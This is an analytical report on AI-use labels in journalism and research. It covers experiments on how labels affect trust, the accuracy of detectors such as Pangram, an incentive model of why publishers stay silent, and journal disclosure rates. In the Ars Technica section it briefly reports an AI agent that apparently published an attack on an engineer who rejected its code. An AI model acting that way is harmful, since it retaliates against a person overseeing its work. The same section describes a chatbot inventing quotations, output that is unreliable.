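| Experiment | When | Who took part | What the label was on | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | August–September 2023 | 1,976 Americans | Headlines | Accuracy, 4% |
| Toff and Simon | 2023 | 1,483 Americans | Articles | Trust in the outlet, 4% |
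| Altay and Gilardi, second experiment | March 2024 | 3,003 Americans and Britons | Headlines | Accuracy, 2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mid-2024 | 3,861 Britons | An article | Accuracy, 4% |

That effect is small, and it is consistent even though the experiments used very different materials. Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, a summary from the University of Virginia's business school, reports a much larger drop of 7 to 14 percentage points in two experiments with more than 4,000 people. It seems to describe work that Chiara Longoni and colleagues published in 2022, for which Altay and Gilardi calculate drops of only 1.9 and 3.6 points. The difference may come from how the drops were counted, but the smaller figures fit the later experiments better.

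The damage also seems limited to the labelled item. Neither of Altay and Gilardi's experiments found that AI labels reduced trust in news or journalists generally, and the label in Wang and colleagues' experiment didn't make people more worried about misinformation.

All this evidence is more than two years old, and AI writes much better now than ChatGPT 3.5 did. Better writing alone probably won't remove the penalty, since people marked down the labelled headlines even though they had preferred the machine's versions when they didn't know the source. The effect also predates chatbots. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated news articles more favourably when told that a person rather than a computer had written them, although the computer's versions had scored higher on credibility when readers didn't know the source. Familiarity could change the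 result, because the public has had far more practice with AI since 2024.

### Labels on real stories

Most of these participants read about a fictional outlet or saw headlines with no outlet attached. In work published in 2025, Trusting News and Toff tested labels on real journalism. Ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland wrote disclosures for stories in which they had used AI for tasks including summaries, translation and podcasts. A journalist had reviewed the content in every case, and most of the disclosures mentioned this. Each disclosure ended with an invitation to take a survey.

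Of the readers who responded, 42% said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story they had just read, and 30% said more likely. Trusting News incorrectly describes the 42% as a majority. Respondents chose to click through to a survey about AI, and 80% of them had at least a bachelor's degree, so they are a poor guide to how readers in general would react, though they may be a better guide to the people who write to the editor.

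Trusting News and Toff also ran two experiments on Prolific, with 3,995 and 2,008 participants, to compare different uses of AI. Disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents lowered trust in the news organisation by a small but statistically significant amount. Disclosing an AI first draft or an AI summary also lowered trust, but not by enough to rule out chance. Disclosing AI translation made almost no difference.

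Practitioners would predict nearly the opposite, since many of them think readers need to be told about drafting and hardly any think so about transcription. But an effect that just reaches statistical significance can be almost the same size as one that just misses it, so the results don't establish that readers mind transcription more. The translation and summary tests also used real articles from Swiss Info and USA Today and linked to their AI policies, while the other tests used an invented outlet. A familiar name, rather than the type of task, may have reassured readers.

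### What people hold against a user of AI

It isn't obvious why readers would trust a publisher less for labelling an article they find just as accurate. The most thorough attempt to explain this comes from outside journalism. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants in all. In every one, people who disclosed using AI lost trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives some of the figures. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that AI had helped with grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. These falls look much bigger than the ones for news, but the comparison is uncertain because Ober doesn't explain how the researchers calculated the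 percentages.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann say they think disclosing AI use lowers trust because it weakens legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job in the proper way. People may doubt whether this is the normal way to do the work, whether the person is committed to it, and whether the result is really theirs. Schilke and Reimann imagine a manager who admits that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her colleagues may trust her decision less because she seems to have sidestepped her own judgement, even if the tool helped her to be objective. In a further experiment, disclosure increased all three doubts, and trust fell as well.

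This would explain why Toff and Simon's participants could accept the story but still rate the outlet lower. It also fits the reaction to Druckenmiller's op-ed. Critics doubted his commitment, and some also doubted his authorship, but they didn't dispute anything he wrote about bonds.

In the thirteen experiments, people who disclosed their AI use lost trust, but people lost even more when someone else revealed it, for example after running the text through a detector. The penalty for disclosure gives newsrooms a motive to keep quiet, but doing so protects trust only if nobody finds out.

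### What readers imagine AI did

"AI-generated" can describe anything from a tidied paragraph to an article that no person has seen. Altay and Gilardi's second experiment tested which of these readers have in mind. In March 2024 they showed ten headlines to 3,003 people in the United States and Britain. Some saw the label without an explanation, and others first read one of three definitions:

- A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style.
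- A journalist chose the topic and supplied the sources, and AI wrote a first draft.
- AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

The unexplained label lowered ratings by 0.10 points on the six-point scales compared with no label, and the label defined as full automation lowered them by 0.08. The label had no statistically significant effect with either of the other two definitions. People who see "AI-generated" without an explanation therefore seem to assume that no journalist was involved, and this assumption is what makes the headline less credible to them.

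The definition about a first draft almost exactly describes how the Plain Dealer works. Stating this plainly could reduce readers' belief in the newspaper's stories very little, and by less than a bare "AI-generated" label would. But participants in the experiment read the definition twice and answered a question about it before they saw any headlines. A reader who glances at a note on a phone won't learn it nearly as well.

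Toff and Simon's label was an extreme case, because they adapted it from the website of a company that calls its software "fully autonomous". Even so, the loss of trust mostly disappeared when the article ended with links to the news reports the AI had drawn on. Perhaps readers worry less about who put the facts together when they can see where the facts came from. No other experiment described here tests a source list, and newsrooms could easily try one.

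Knowing more about the technology may also reduce the damage a label does. Wang and colleagues gave half their participants a short neutral text explaining that generative AI can produce human-like writing and that news outlets had begun to use it. They expected this to make the label more damaging, but the label lowered perceived accuracy by only about 0.08 points among people who had read the explanation, compared with about 0.24 among those who hadn't. Just over half of those who read it had previously heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the label may have surprised them less once they knew that newsrooms ordinarily use it.

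Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the disclosure said that AI had only done the proofreading or that a person had reviewed its output. It made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. *The authenticity penalty*, a trade-magazine report on 16 experiments with more than 27,000 participants, describes a similar effect in creative writing, where readers valued a piece less even if a person had worked with the AI.

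These findings are compatible if the two sets of experiments measured different things. Altay and Gilardi asked readers whether headlines were true, and AI proofreading does not change how likely an article is to be true. Schilke and Reimann measured how much people trusted someone who had used AI. Readers who learn that a columnist used AI to polish her prose may still believe what she wrote but trust her less.

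### More detail, or less

The two experiments that varied how much newsrooms disclosed about their AI use reached opposite conclusions. In Trusting News's first experiment, some participants learned only that AI was used. A second group also learned how it was used, a third learned how and that a person had reviewed the result, and a fourth learned all of this and why AI was used. Confidence in the news organisation rose as the label became more informative, but it was highest among people who saw no label or one stating that the newsroom had not used AI.

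Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, found that readers trusted articles less when the AI disclosure was more detailed. They recruited 40 people on and around a research campus and gave each of them twelve short articles that ChatGPT-4o had either lightly edited or largely written. The first four articles had no disclosure. Some participants then read articles with a single line at the top, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." Others saw a paragraph that listed what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Participants rated each article for fairness, bias and accuracy, for a maximum score of 15.

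Articles with a one-line disclosure scored 10.4 on average, about the same as the 10.3 for articles without any disclosure. Articles with a long disclosure scored 9.9. The drop came entirely from lifestyle stories, while political stories scored about the same in all three conditions. At the end of each set, participants said whether they would subscribe to the outlet. Half said they would when there was no disclosure, compared with 44% after one-line disclosures and 28% after long ones.

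The study is small, so these percentages are less impressive than they look. The analysis excluded six of the 40 participants because they hadn't noticed or read a disclosure, despite being told to read it first. Of the remaining 34, 18 saw the long version. The lowest subscription rate, 22% for the mostly AI-written articles with long disclosures, represents four people. Everyone read the undisclosed articles first, so tiredness or boredom may also explain some of the decline. The long notice mentioned the AI's part in "initial story development, writing, and factual synthesis", which may have alarmed people in a way that a mention of transcription would not.

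Trusting News had about a hundred times as many participants as the campus study, so its finding that detail helps deserves more weight. But its participants each saw one disclosure on one story. Readers who see the same paragraph-long disclosure on article after article may respond more like the campus participants, several of whom compared the long version to the cookie notices that everyone accepts without reading.

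The participants on the campus still preferred the long version, by 22 to 11, and 24 of the 34 thought governments should regulate AI disclosure in the news. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* returns to the same 34 people and collects the designs they suggested:

- a long disclosure with the key steps highlighted
- a short label with an "i" button that opens the details
- one statement covering everything the outlet does with AI
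- a bar showing the proportions of human and machine work
- a badge for responsible use
- a label for articles made without AI

Prajod argues that the designs that leave the details one click away would inform readers without the loss of trust, but nobody had tested these mock-ups on readers. Trusting News did test something similar, a notice that appeared only when readers moved the cursor over a label. It was noticed by 44% of people, and by 26% on the translated story, while more than 80% noticed a disclosure in the sidebar or at the foot of the article. Trusting News suggests that such labels might be a "happy medium", since they offer the disclosure to anyone who wants it without attracting unwanted attention. But if they avoid attention mainly because most people miss them, they help the newsroom without informing readers. A short visible line, with the details behind a button, would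 avoid this. *More Human or More AI?* (2026), by Amber Kusters and colleagues, goes further, with visual disclosures such as timelines of who did which task, so that readers can see the human share of the work as well as the machine's.

### Whose trust falls

In Toff and Simon's experiment, the AI label reduced trust in the outlet most among people who had trusted the news most to begin with. It made no difference to those who didn't trust the news at all. The label also lowered trust among people who could correctly answer questions about how journalists work, but not among those who knew little about it. Toff and Simon had expected the most distrustful people to see AI as an improvement on journalists, but they found no sign of that.

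Trusting News's first experiment found a similar pattern with a larger sample. It also found that the people reassured by a fuller explanation were those who trust the news. Its reader survey seems to contradict this, because people who distrusted the media more often said that the disclosure had lowered their trust. The difference probably comes from the questions. Someone who already rates an outlet at 2 out of 10 can't mark it down much further, but can easily say in a survey that AI is one more reason not to trust it.

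Readers' reactions to AI labels varied with age and AI use. Among the newsrooms' readers, 31% of people under 35 said they were much less likely to trust the story, compared with 20% of those aged 55 or over, although younger people used AI more. Yet more than 40% of those who used AI at least weekly said the disclosure made them more likely to trust the story. Schilke and Reimann found that favourable attitudes towards technology reduced the trust penalty but did not remove it. They wrote in an article on the University of Arizona's website that it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

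Editors who label AI use therefore lose trust mostly among loyal readers who know how reporting works. These readers are also the most likely to read a proper explanation and be persuaded by it.

### The articles without a label

Suppose the newspaper labels the Spanish translation of its library story but not an AI-written brief about parking fees. A reader who had never wondered about the brief may now conclude that a person wrote it, because the newspaper seems to disclose its use of AI. Without any labels, the newspaper would only have been silent about how the brief was written, but labeling the translation gives readers a reason to believe something false about the brief.

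Fact-checking has a similar effect, called the implied truth effect. When only some false stories carry a warning, people find the others more believable. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain to participants how the labelling works.

Whether AI labels do the same is less certain. Altay and Gilardi found no statistically significant change in how people rated unlabelled headlines in either experiment. In the second, where the difference was 0.04 points, they had told all participants, including those who would see no labels, that any AI-generated headline would be labelled. The comparison group may therefore have assumed that every headline was human-made, which would have hidden any effect of the labels. The first experiment gave no such instruction and didn't find a significant effect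 either. Altay and Gilardi think that people expect unlabelled headlines to be human-made anyway. The Trusting News result is consistent with this, because confidence was highest both when there was no label and when a label stated that the newsroom had used no AI.

Experiments on headlines can't settle how AI labels affect belief in posts with pictures. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out that an earlier experiment on image labels used only misleading images made by AI. It therefore couldn't test whether the lack of a label makes people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. A real photograph can have nothing to do with the claim beside it, so knowing that an image wasn't made by AI is a poor reason to believe a post.

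Mixing labelled and unlabelled items can also make the penalty worse. In 2019 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans, and said that AI had written some or all of them. Believing that AI had written a profile lowered trust only if people thought the set included both human and AI profiles. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect. News and the books on Amazon are now such mixtures, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* observes that Amazon buyers can suspect any title because they have no way to check it. The Airbnb result is old and did not involve news, but it suggests that an outlet may lose more trust by labelling AI articles one by one than by describing its practice once for everything it publishes.

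These side effects matter most when labelling is patchy. An outlet that labels every article above its threshold, and tells readers what the threshold is, gives them a good basis for interpreting its unlabelled articles. Voluntary labelling across the internet doesn't provide that basis, because the publishers with the most to hide are the least likely to label, and readers can't tell their unlabelled articles from those of writers who don't use AI.

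### Is the penalty a reason not to disclose?

The experiments suggest that disclosure usually fails to increase trust. A stronger argument against labels is that they lower people's belief in true headlines as much as in false ones, so a reader who sees one on an accurate report of the library vote becomes a little less likely to believe it. Part of this reaction comes from a mistaken idea of what the AI did. Honest newsrooms also lose readers' trust by disclosing, while those that say nothing keep it. Wang and colleagues, who don't oppose labelling, advise policymakers to weigh transparency against the risk of undermining accurate information.

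The opposite answer is that readers lose trust because they have learned something that matters to them. If customers order less fish after learning that it was frozen, that doesn't justify hiding it from them. Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* takes this side, arguing that readers keep asking for disclosure, that most journalism codes support it, and that concealment could do more damage in the end. Toff and Simon's results support this answer. Participants who were told that AI wrote the article rated it as accurate as the others did but still thought less of the outlet, and readers are entitled to care about how an outlet works.

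Neither answer explains the whole penalty. Some of it disappears when readers learn what the AI actually did, so a clearer label can correct that misunderstanding. The penalty that remains after an honest explanation, as it did for Schilke and Reimann, is harder to dismiss. Readers may still be unreasonable, as they would be if they thought less of a columnist for dictating, but they have better reason to doubt machine-written news. The researchers who tested headlines made sure that the labelled ones were as true as the unlabelled ones, and real newspapers offer no such guarantee. In the audit of American newspapers, invented claims were far more common in the articles flagged as AI-generated, so a reader may be right to trust an unfamiliar site a little less after seeing a label.

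The case against disclosure is strongest for uses such as transcription. In Trusting News's experiment, telling readers about it lowered their trust, and if the reporter has checked the quotes against the recording, the disclosure doesn't help readers judge the story. The case is weakest for articles that AI has drafted. If an editor doesn't disclose this because readers would mind, the editor is conceding that it matters to them.

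## Why most AI use goes undisclosed

An editor who expects readers to mind has an obvious motive to keep quiet. Judging by American newspapers, most do.

### The newspaper audit

The best evidence comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, an audit of 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. The audit ran all of them through Pangram, the detector that later scored Druckenmiller's op-ed as 100% AI. Pangram flagged 17,059 articles, about 9%. It labelled 57% of those AI-generated and the rest "mixed", meaning that only some passages looked human.

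AI text was more common at small newspapers. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at those with a print circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Weather was the topic with the most AI text. Pangram flagged 74.4% of weather stories at newspapers belonging to Advance Publications, which owns the Plain Dealer. Few readers would object to a machine-written forecast, but Pangram also flagged 11.7% of health stories across all the newspapers and some replies in *Dear Annie*, a popular advice column.

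Pangram flagged AI use in 0.71% of news articles but 4.56% of opinion pieces in The New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal that summer. Most of the writers behind the flagged pieces were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. The rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5%.

The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, to see whether the author or publisher had disclosed AI use. Seven authors and 12 publishers had. An earlier check of 100 articles had found five disclosures. Pangram had labelled every article in that check AI-generated rather than mixed, so AI had probably done more than tidy a paragraph. Most of the newspapers weren't breaking a public promise, since 91 of the 100 in the earlier check had no public AI policy. Seven allowed AI on conditions and two banned it.

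A year later, Semafor counted AI writing in opinion pages that did have rules. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Pangram rated 10 of 310 guest columns published within a month in the same three newspapers as at least 80% AI, and another 40 as partly AI. The total, 16%, is much higher than the audit's 4.56%, but the audit included staff columnists, so the two figures don't show how fast AI use grew. The Times bans AI in "developing and drafting guest essays", but Pangram flagged 12 of its guest essays in whole or in part. The Post makes guest writers confirm that they didn't use AI or editing software to create or manipulate their submission, but Pangram flagged 17 of its columns.

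Albergotti was surprised the number was so low, and guesses that the other 260 writers avoided AI because it writes badly and they feared embarrassment.

### What a detector flag means

All these counts depend on software that analyzes only the finished text. Pangram divides a text into windows of roughly 250 to 350 words, so an 800-word op-ed has only about three. It estimates the probability that each window contains AI text and flags any window above 0.75. The score is the share of the text that falls in flagged windows. A score of 100% therefore means that every window was flagged, but a person may still have written many of the sentences.

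This explanation comes from NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI research conference, whose organisers used Pangram to screen submissions. They also showed how much the score depends on the settings, as 42.7% of the papers scored 90% or more with the default windows, compared with 12.7% with windows of about 100 words.

Pangram scored a Post column by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, as 100% AI. Schnell told Semafor that he had written it from his own thinking, then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. The score can't confirm or refute his account, or show whether he broke a rule, which depends on what he did and on how the Post defines "manipulated". Schnell, who is from Venezuela, pointed out that detectors may be biased against people who aren't native English speakers, and Stanford research has suggested the same.

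Detectors also miss some AI-written text. The audit found a Calexico Chronicle article that Pangram classified as human-written, although it included a quote that a source had apparently composed with AI. The reporter may not have known. In tests by NeurIPS, Pangram never flagged a passage if AI had written 20% of it or less.

The cleanest way to measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing is to test it on texts published before ChatGPT existed. In the audit, Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 such opinion pieces, or 0.10%. That is low, but it is a hundred times the 0.001% that Pangram's own staff report for news text. Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, a study of submissions to cancer journals, reports a rate of 0.22% for abstracts from the same period. The rate could be higher today if people who read a lot of chatbot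 prose have begun to write like it.

### How many flagged writers are innocent?

The share of flagged writers who are innocent depends partly on how many writers used AI, so a false positive rate of 0.1% doesn't mean that 0.1% of flagged writers are innocent.

Suppose newspapers publish 10,000 guest op-eds and AI wrote a substantial part of 5% of them. Suppose also that the detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

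1. AI helped write 500 op-eds, and the detector flags 400 of them.
2. People wrote the other 9,500 unaided, and the detector flags 9.5 of them.
3. Of about 410 flagged writers, 9.5 are innocent, which is 2.3%, or one in 43.

In general, if *p* is the share of AI texts, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the innocent share of flagged texts is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The 80% detection rate is a guess, but even if the detector caught only half of the AI op-eds, the innocent share would still be under 4%.

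The other two numbers matter a great deal. The news pages of the big national papers contain far less AI than their opinion pages, so a much larger share of the same detector's accusations there are false. A weaker detector does even worse. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the detector Originality.AI on 7,251 articles in JAMA Network Open. It flagged only 6 of the 15 articles whose authors had acknowledged AI help with the writing. In the months before chatbots became popular, it flagged between 0% and 2.2% of each month's articles. The table's last row uses 40% and 1%, based on those results, although 15 articles are too few for a reliable detection rate.

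| Setting | Share of AI texts | Detection rate | False positive rate | Flagged per 10,000 | Innocent among the flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest op-eds, good detector | 5% | 80% | 0.1% | 410 | 2.3% |
| National news pages, good detector | 0.5% | 80% | 0.1% | 50 | 20% |
| Guest op-eds, weaker detector | 5% | 40% | 1% | 295 | 32% |

On these assumptions, an editor who ran a national newspaper's news pages through Pangram and disciplined every reporter it flagged would punish one in five of them unfairly. Semafor's count is more reliable. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector would wrongly flag about 0.3 of 310 columns, so nearly all of the 50 flagged columns probably did involve AI. The count doesn't show how much AI they involved or whether Schnell's account is right.

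The table counts writers as innocent only if they didn't use AI. Writers who used it within the newspaper's rules count as guilty, so the table understates the share of flagged writers who did nothing wrong. Detectors also disagree. Of 500 articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated, GPTZero classified 108 as human. The audit's researchers attribute this to how the two programs treat mixed text, which is plausible, but neither detector's results can be assumed correct when judging the other.

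### When silence pays

A publisher that has used AI to draft an article can label it and lose some trust, or say nothing and risk losing more if someone finds out. Suppose the publisher would lose *L* in trust by labeling the article and *E* if exposed, and the chance of exposure is *q*. Silence then loses *qE* in trust on average, so a publisher that cares only about trust will say nothing when *q* is less than *L*/*E*.

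In Toff and Simon's experiment, the label cut trust in the outlet from 5.9 to 5.5 on a ten-point scale, so *L* is 0.4. Nobody seems to have measured *E* for a newspaper, but exposure reduced trust more than disclosure did in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, so *E* should be larger than 0.4. If *E* is three times as large, the break-even chance is 0.4/1.2, or one in three, and the publisher should label the article only if the risk of exposure is higher than that. If a label that explained what the AI did halved *L* to 0.2, the break-even chance would fall to one in six.

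Even an extreme value of *E* doesn't lower the break-even chance much. The outlet can't lose more trust through exposure than it has, which is 5.9 points. If it lost all of that, the break-even chance would still be 0.4/5.9, or nearly 7%.

The chance of exposure for a single article is probably far below 7%. If outsiders had publicly exposed 170 of the 17,059 articles that Pangram flagged in the audit, which seems generous, the chance would be about 1%. Many exposures are accidental. Tobitt's (2026) tracker, *AI journalism mistakes*, describes outlets that discovered a freelancer was fictitious when the name on an invoice didn't match the byline. Others start with a suspicious reader. Landymore's Futurism article, *Study*, recounts how the editor of a literary newsletter complained on X that a "Modern Love" column in the New York Times read exactly like AI slop. The column's author, Kate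 Gilgan, then told The Atlantic, months after the column was published, that she had used chatbots for "inspiration and guidance and correction".

Staying silent makes less sense for an outlet that uses AI every day. If each article has a 1% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed passes one in three after 41 articles. If an outlet loses the same 1.2 points in a scandal however many articles are involved, and loses 0.4 points in total from labelling, a regular user of AI ought to label from the start. But a small local paper may face a risk well below 1%, and a scandal may reach only a few of its readers, while all of them can see a label. The loss from labelling also comes now, while the loss from a scandal comes later, if at all.

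Guest contributors have the strongest reason not to disclose AI use. They publish one op-ed, so they risk getting caught only once, and the newspaper would share the embarrassment. A staff columnist who relied on AI every week would probably get caught eventually. This fits the audit's finding that AI text is much more common among guests, though columnists may also prefer to write their own columns.

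### How voluntary disclosure unravels

In the early 1980s the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out why disclosure should, in theory, spread without any rule requiring it. The grocer with the freshest eggs will advertise their laying date. Customers then grow suspicious of grocers who don't, so the one with the next-freshest eggs advertises too, and eventually only the grocer with the oldest eggs stays silent. Newspapers that use no AI could start the same process by saying so.

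The argument depends on customers being able to check the date. Newspaper readers mostly can't check whether an outlet used AI, so an outlet that did can claim it didn't or, more safely, say nothing. Readers then have little reason to treat silence as a bad sign, so outlets don't come under pressure to disclose.

Nondisclosure can also spread. Suppose ten newspapers draft articles with AI and all of them label it. One drops its labels and avoids the loss of trust that comes with them, and because the other nine still label theirs, readers may take its articles for human work. The others notice and follow. The last newspaper with labels then looks like the only one using AI, though all ten do. It may also lose more trust than it did before, because rare labels make AI use look less normal, which is one of Schilke and Reimann's explanations for the loss of trust.

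Something like this may have happened in Norway, where VG and Dagbladet both moved away from clear labels, although Dagbladet gave a different reason. The same reasoning suggests that the penalty for labeling would be smaller if every outlet did it. Wang and colleagues' finding that a short explanation of generative AI shrank the penalty is consistent with this. But no newspaper can make labels normal by itself, which is the best argument for a rule that binds everyone.

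### Ars Technica had a rule

Ars Technica's policy required clear labels on AI-generated material, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. On 13 February 2026, the site published a story by Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code written by an AI agent. The agent had apparently published an attack on him. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the story attributed to him.

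Two days later Ars Technica replaced the story with an *Editor's Note* (2026), in which editor-in-chief Ken Fisher admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations and that publishing them violated the site's written policy. Staff had reviewed recent work and found no other cases. The site later dismissed Edwards, Futurism reported.

The incentive model explains this case badly. Edwards said that he hadn't used AI to write the article, but that a chatbot had summarised his notes and he had accidentally included something it had invented. If so, he never weighed a label against the risk of exposure, because he didn't know there was anything to label. Harsher penalties for concealment wouldn't have helped, and a detector would probably have classified the article as human-written. Checking each quote against the notes or recording would have caught the error.

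The model is more useful for understanding how the breach was discovered. Shambaugh knew what he had said and had good reason to complain. If the chatbot had instead invented a detail about the software's history, perhaps nobody would have noticed.

Two Australian cases in Tobitt's tracker fit the model better. The news site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT for editing, against its strict policy. The Sydney Morning Herald withdrew a piece by an academic who had acknowledged that AI helped her write it. Both decisions are defensible, but other contributors will have learned that admitting AI use can get their article withdrawn.

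### Journals that require a statement

Scholarly journals offer a much larger test, because many have for years required authors to disclose AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals, about 70% of which had AI policies, nearly all requiring disclosure. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing. They estimate that in early 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. AI text grew as fast in journals with policies as in those without.

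That comparison makes authors look somewhat worse than they are. Some of the policies may be newer than the papers, and a few journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see. Studies of submissions avoid both problems. BMJ Group has required authors to disclose and describe their AI use since April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* that 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts did so, while 50–76% of researchers in surveys reported using AI. The JAMA Network's medical journals require authors to answer a question about AI. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts there declared AI use. The rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% in under two years.

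A researcher who uses AI may not have used it on a particular manuscript, so the surveys exaggerate the gap. Wolfrath and colleagues compared disclosure with detection in the same articles. Originality.AI flagged 195 articles in JAMA Network Open, and six of them (3.1%) disclosed AI writing. Some of the 195 must be false positives. If the false-positive rate was 1%, about 72 were wrongly flagged, which leaves roughly 120 genuine cases and raises disclosure to only 5%.

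Statements about AI use were far more common at two computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found them in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 and 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026.

| Where | Papers examined | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Leading journals in all fields (He and Bu) | 75,172 published | 0.1% |
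| 13 JAMA Network journals (Perlis and colleagues) | 82,829 submitted | 2.7% |
| 49 BMJ Group journals (AlFayyad and colleagues) | 25,114 submitted | 5.7% |
| EMNLP 2025 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | 3,216 accepted | 40% |
| ICLR 2026 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | 19,525 submitted | 64% |

The medical results are what the model predicts if a journal asks the question and never checks the answer. The chance of exposure is close to zero, so even a small penalty for disclosing is enough to keep authors quiet. They have reason to fear one. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, observes that journals don't explain how they treat a disclosure, so authors may worry that a manuscript will score lower if they admit AI polished it. In the cancer journals that Evanko and Di Natale studied, editors were substantially more likely to reject manuscripts with AI text before peer review.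 This may be because weak papers contain more AI text, but authors who hear about the pattern are still unlikely to disclose AI use.

Not all nondisclosure is calculated. Matsubara also notes that many journals require disclosure of AI "editing" but exempt grammar and spelling checks, and authors may honestly disagree about which they did. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which possible reasons for not disclosing included judging one's own use appropriate and regarding AI as normal.

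Computer scientists probably risk less by admitting AI use, since so many of their colleagues use it too, but they mostly disclosed harmless uses. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing, which the researchers Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed thought rarely needed disclosure. Only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, the use those researchers most wanted to know about, though few authors may have done it. Almost half listed things AI had not done. An identical statement appeared in 95 submissions by different authors, and Pangram flagged it as AI-generated. It might be accurate for all of those papers, but it looks like authors pasted it in to satisfy the conference.

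### What enforcement has to change

The formula suggests that a rule works only if it makes exposure more likely, punishes concealment more heavily or makes honesty less damaging. NeurIPS tried the first two in 2026 for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors had to write the papers themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, and declare how they had used it. The organisers tested the AI detector Pangram on 159 papers from another conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, and none scored even 50%. They then rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total. For another 123, they let authors submit a version history to prove their case.

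Papers whose authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration, could be excluded at a score of 50%, while the minimum for all others was 80%. Not disclosing AI use was therefore riskier than disclosing it, which is the reverse of the usual situation.

NeurIPS was less careful about innocent authors. It rejected 77 papers on the score alone, normally without appeal. In its tests Pangram never flagged a permissible use, such as light copy-editing, but those tests used only ten passages, so the true error rate could still be about one in four. Requiring a high score across a whole paper reduces that risk by an unknown amount. A newspaper has far fewer contributors, so it can treat a flag as a reason to phone the writer and ask for notes and drafts. The audit's researchers suggest that reporters log their AI use as they work and that outside contributors make a statement when they submit. The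 Post already collects such statements, but Pangram's 17 flags there suggest that somebody also has to check them.

Making it safer to be honest may matter as much. When Ricardo Hausmann's column turned out to have involved AI, the Financial Times added a note and kept the column online, which gives the next contributor less reason to lie than a deletion would. Journals could promise that a disclosure won't count against a manuscript. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding statements about language help from reviewers, since these statements may reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker. Clearer rules would help authors who stay silent out of confusion. The JAMA Network added a table of AI uses to its guidance in August 2026, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

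Checks also have to continue. In late 2023 the cancer journals banned reviewers from using AI to write their reports. The number of reports that the detector flagged fell from 46 to 34 that quarter, then began to climb again.

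## Fixed rules or case-by-case judgement

NeurIPS could reject papers over AI writing because it had first told authors which uses it allowed. A newsroom can also tell its writers in advance which uses it allows, or it can leave each case to an editor, as the Dutch agency ANP did. Lawyers and philosophers have long studied this choice between a bright-line rule and a standard, and their work explains much of the disagreement about AI labels.

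### When a rule is worth writing

Officials have to find out how fast people can safely drive on a road before they set a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, but drivers then only need to read the sign. A standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" is quick to write, but every driver has to work out what is reasonable, and after a crash a court has to work it out again.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) argues that rules cost more to create, while standards cost more each time someone applies them. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often in much the same form, and standards suit rare or varied ones.

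Suppose a newsroom would spend 180 hours more on a detailed disclosure rule than on the sentence "disclose significant uses of AI", and an editor needs nine minutes longer per item to decide what is significant than to look up the rule. The newsroom recovers the extra hours after 1,200 items. A daily newspaper that uses AI on 100 items a week reaches that number in 12 weeks. A newsletter with two such items a week needs more than 11 years, and AI will have changed so much by then that the rule would have needed several rewrites.

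Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires. A standard's exact requirements are settled only when somebody judges the case afterwards, which is too late for a freelancer who has already filed.

### Too much and too little

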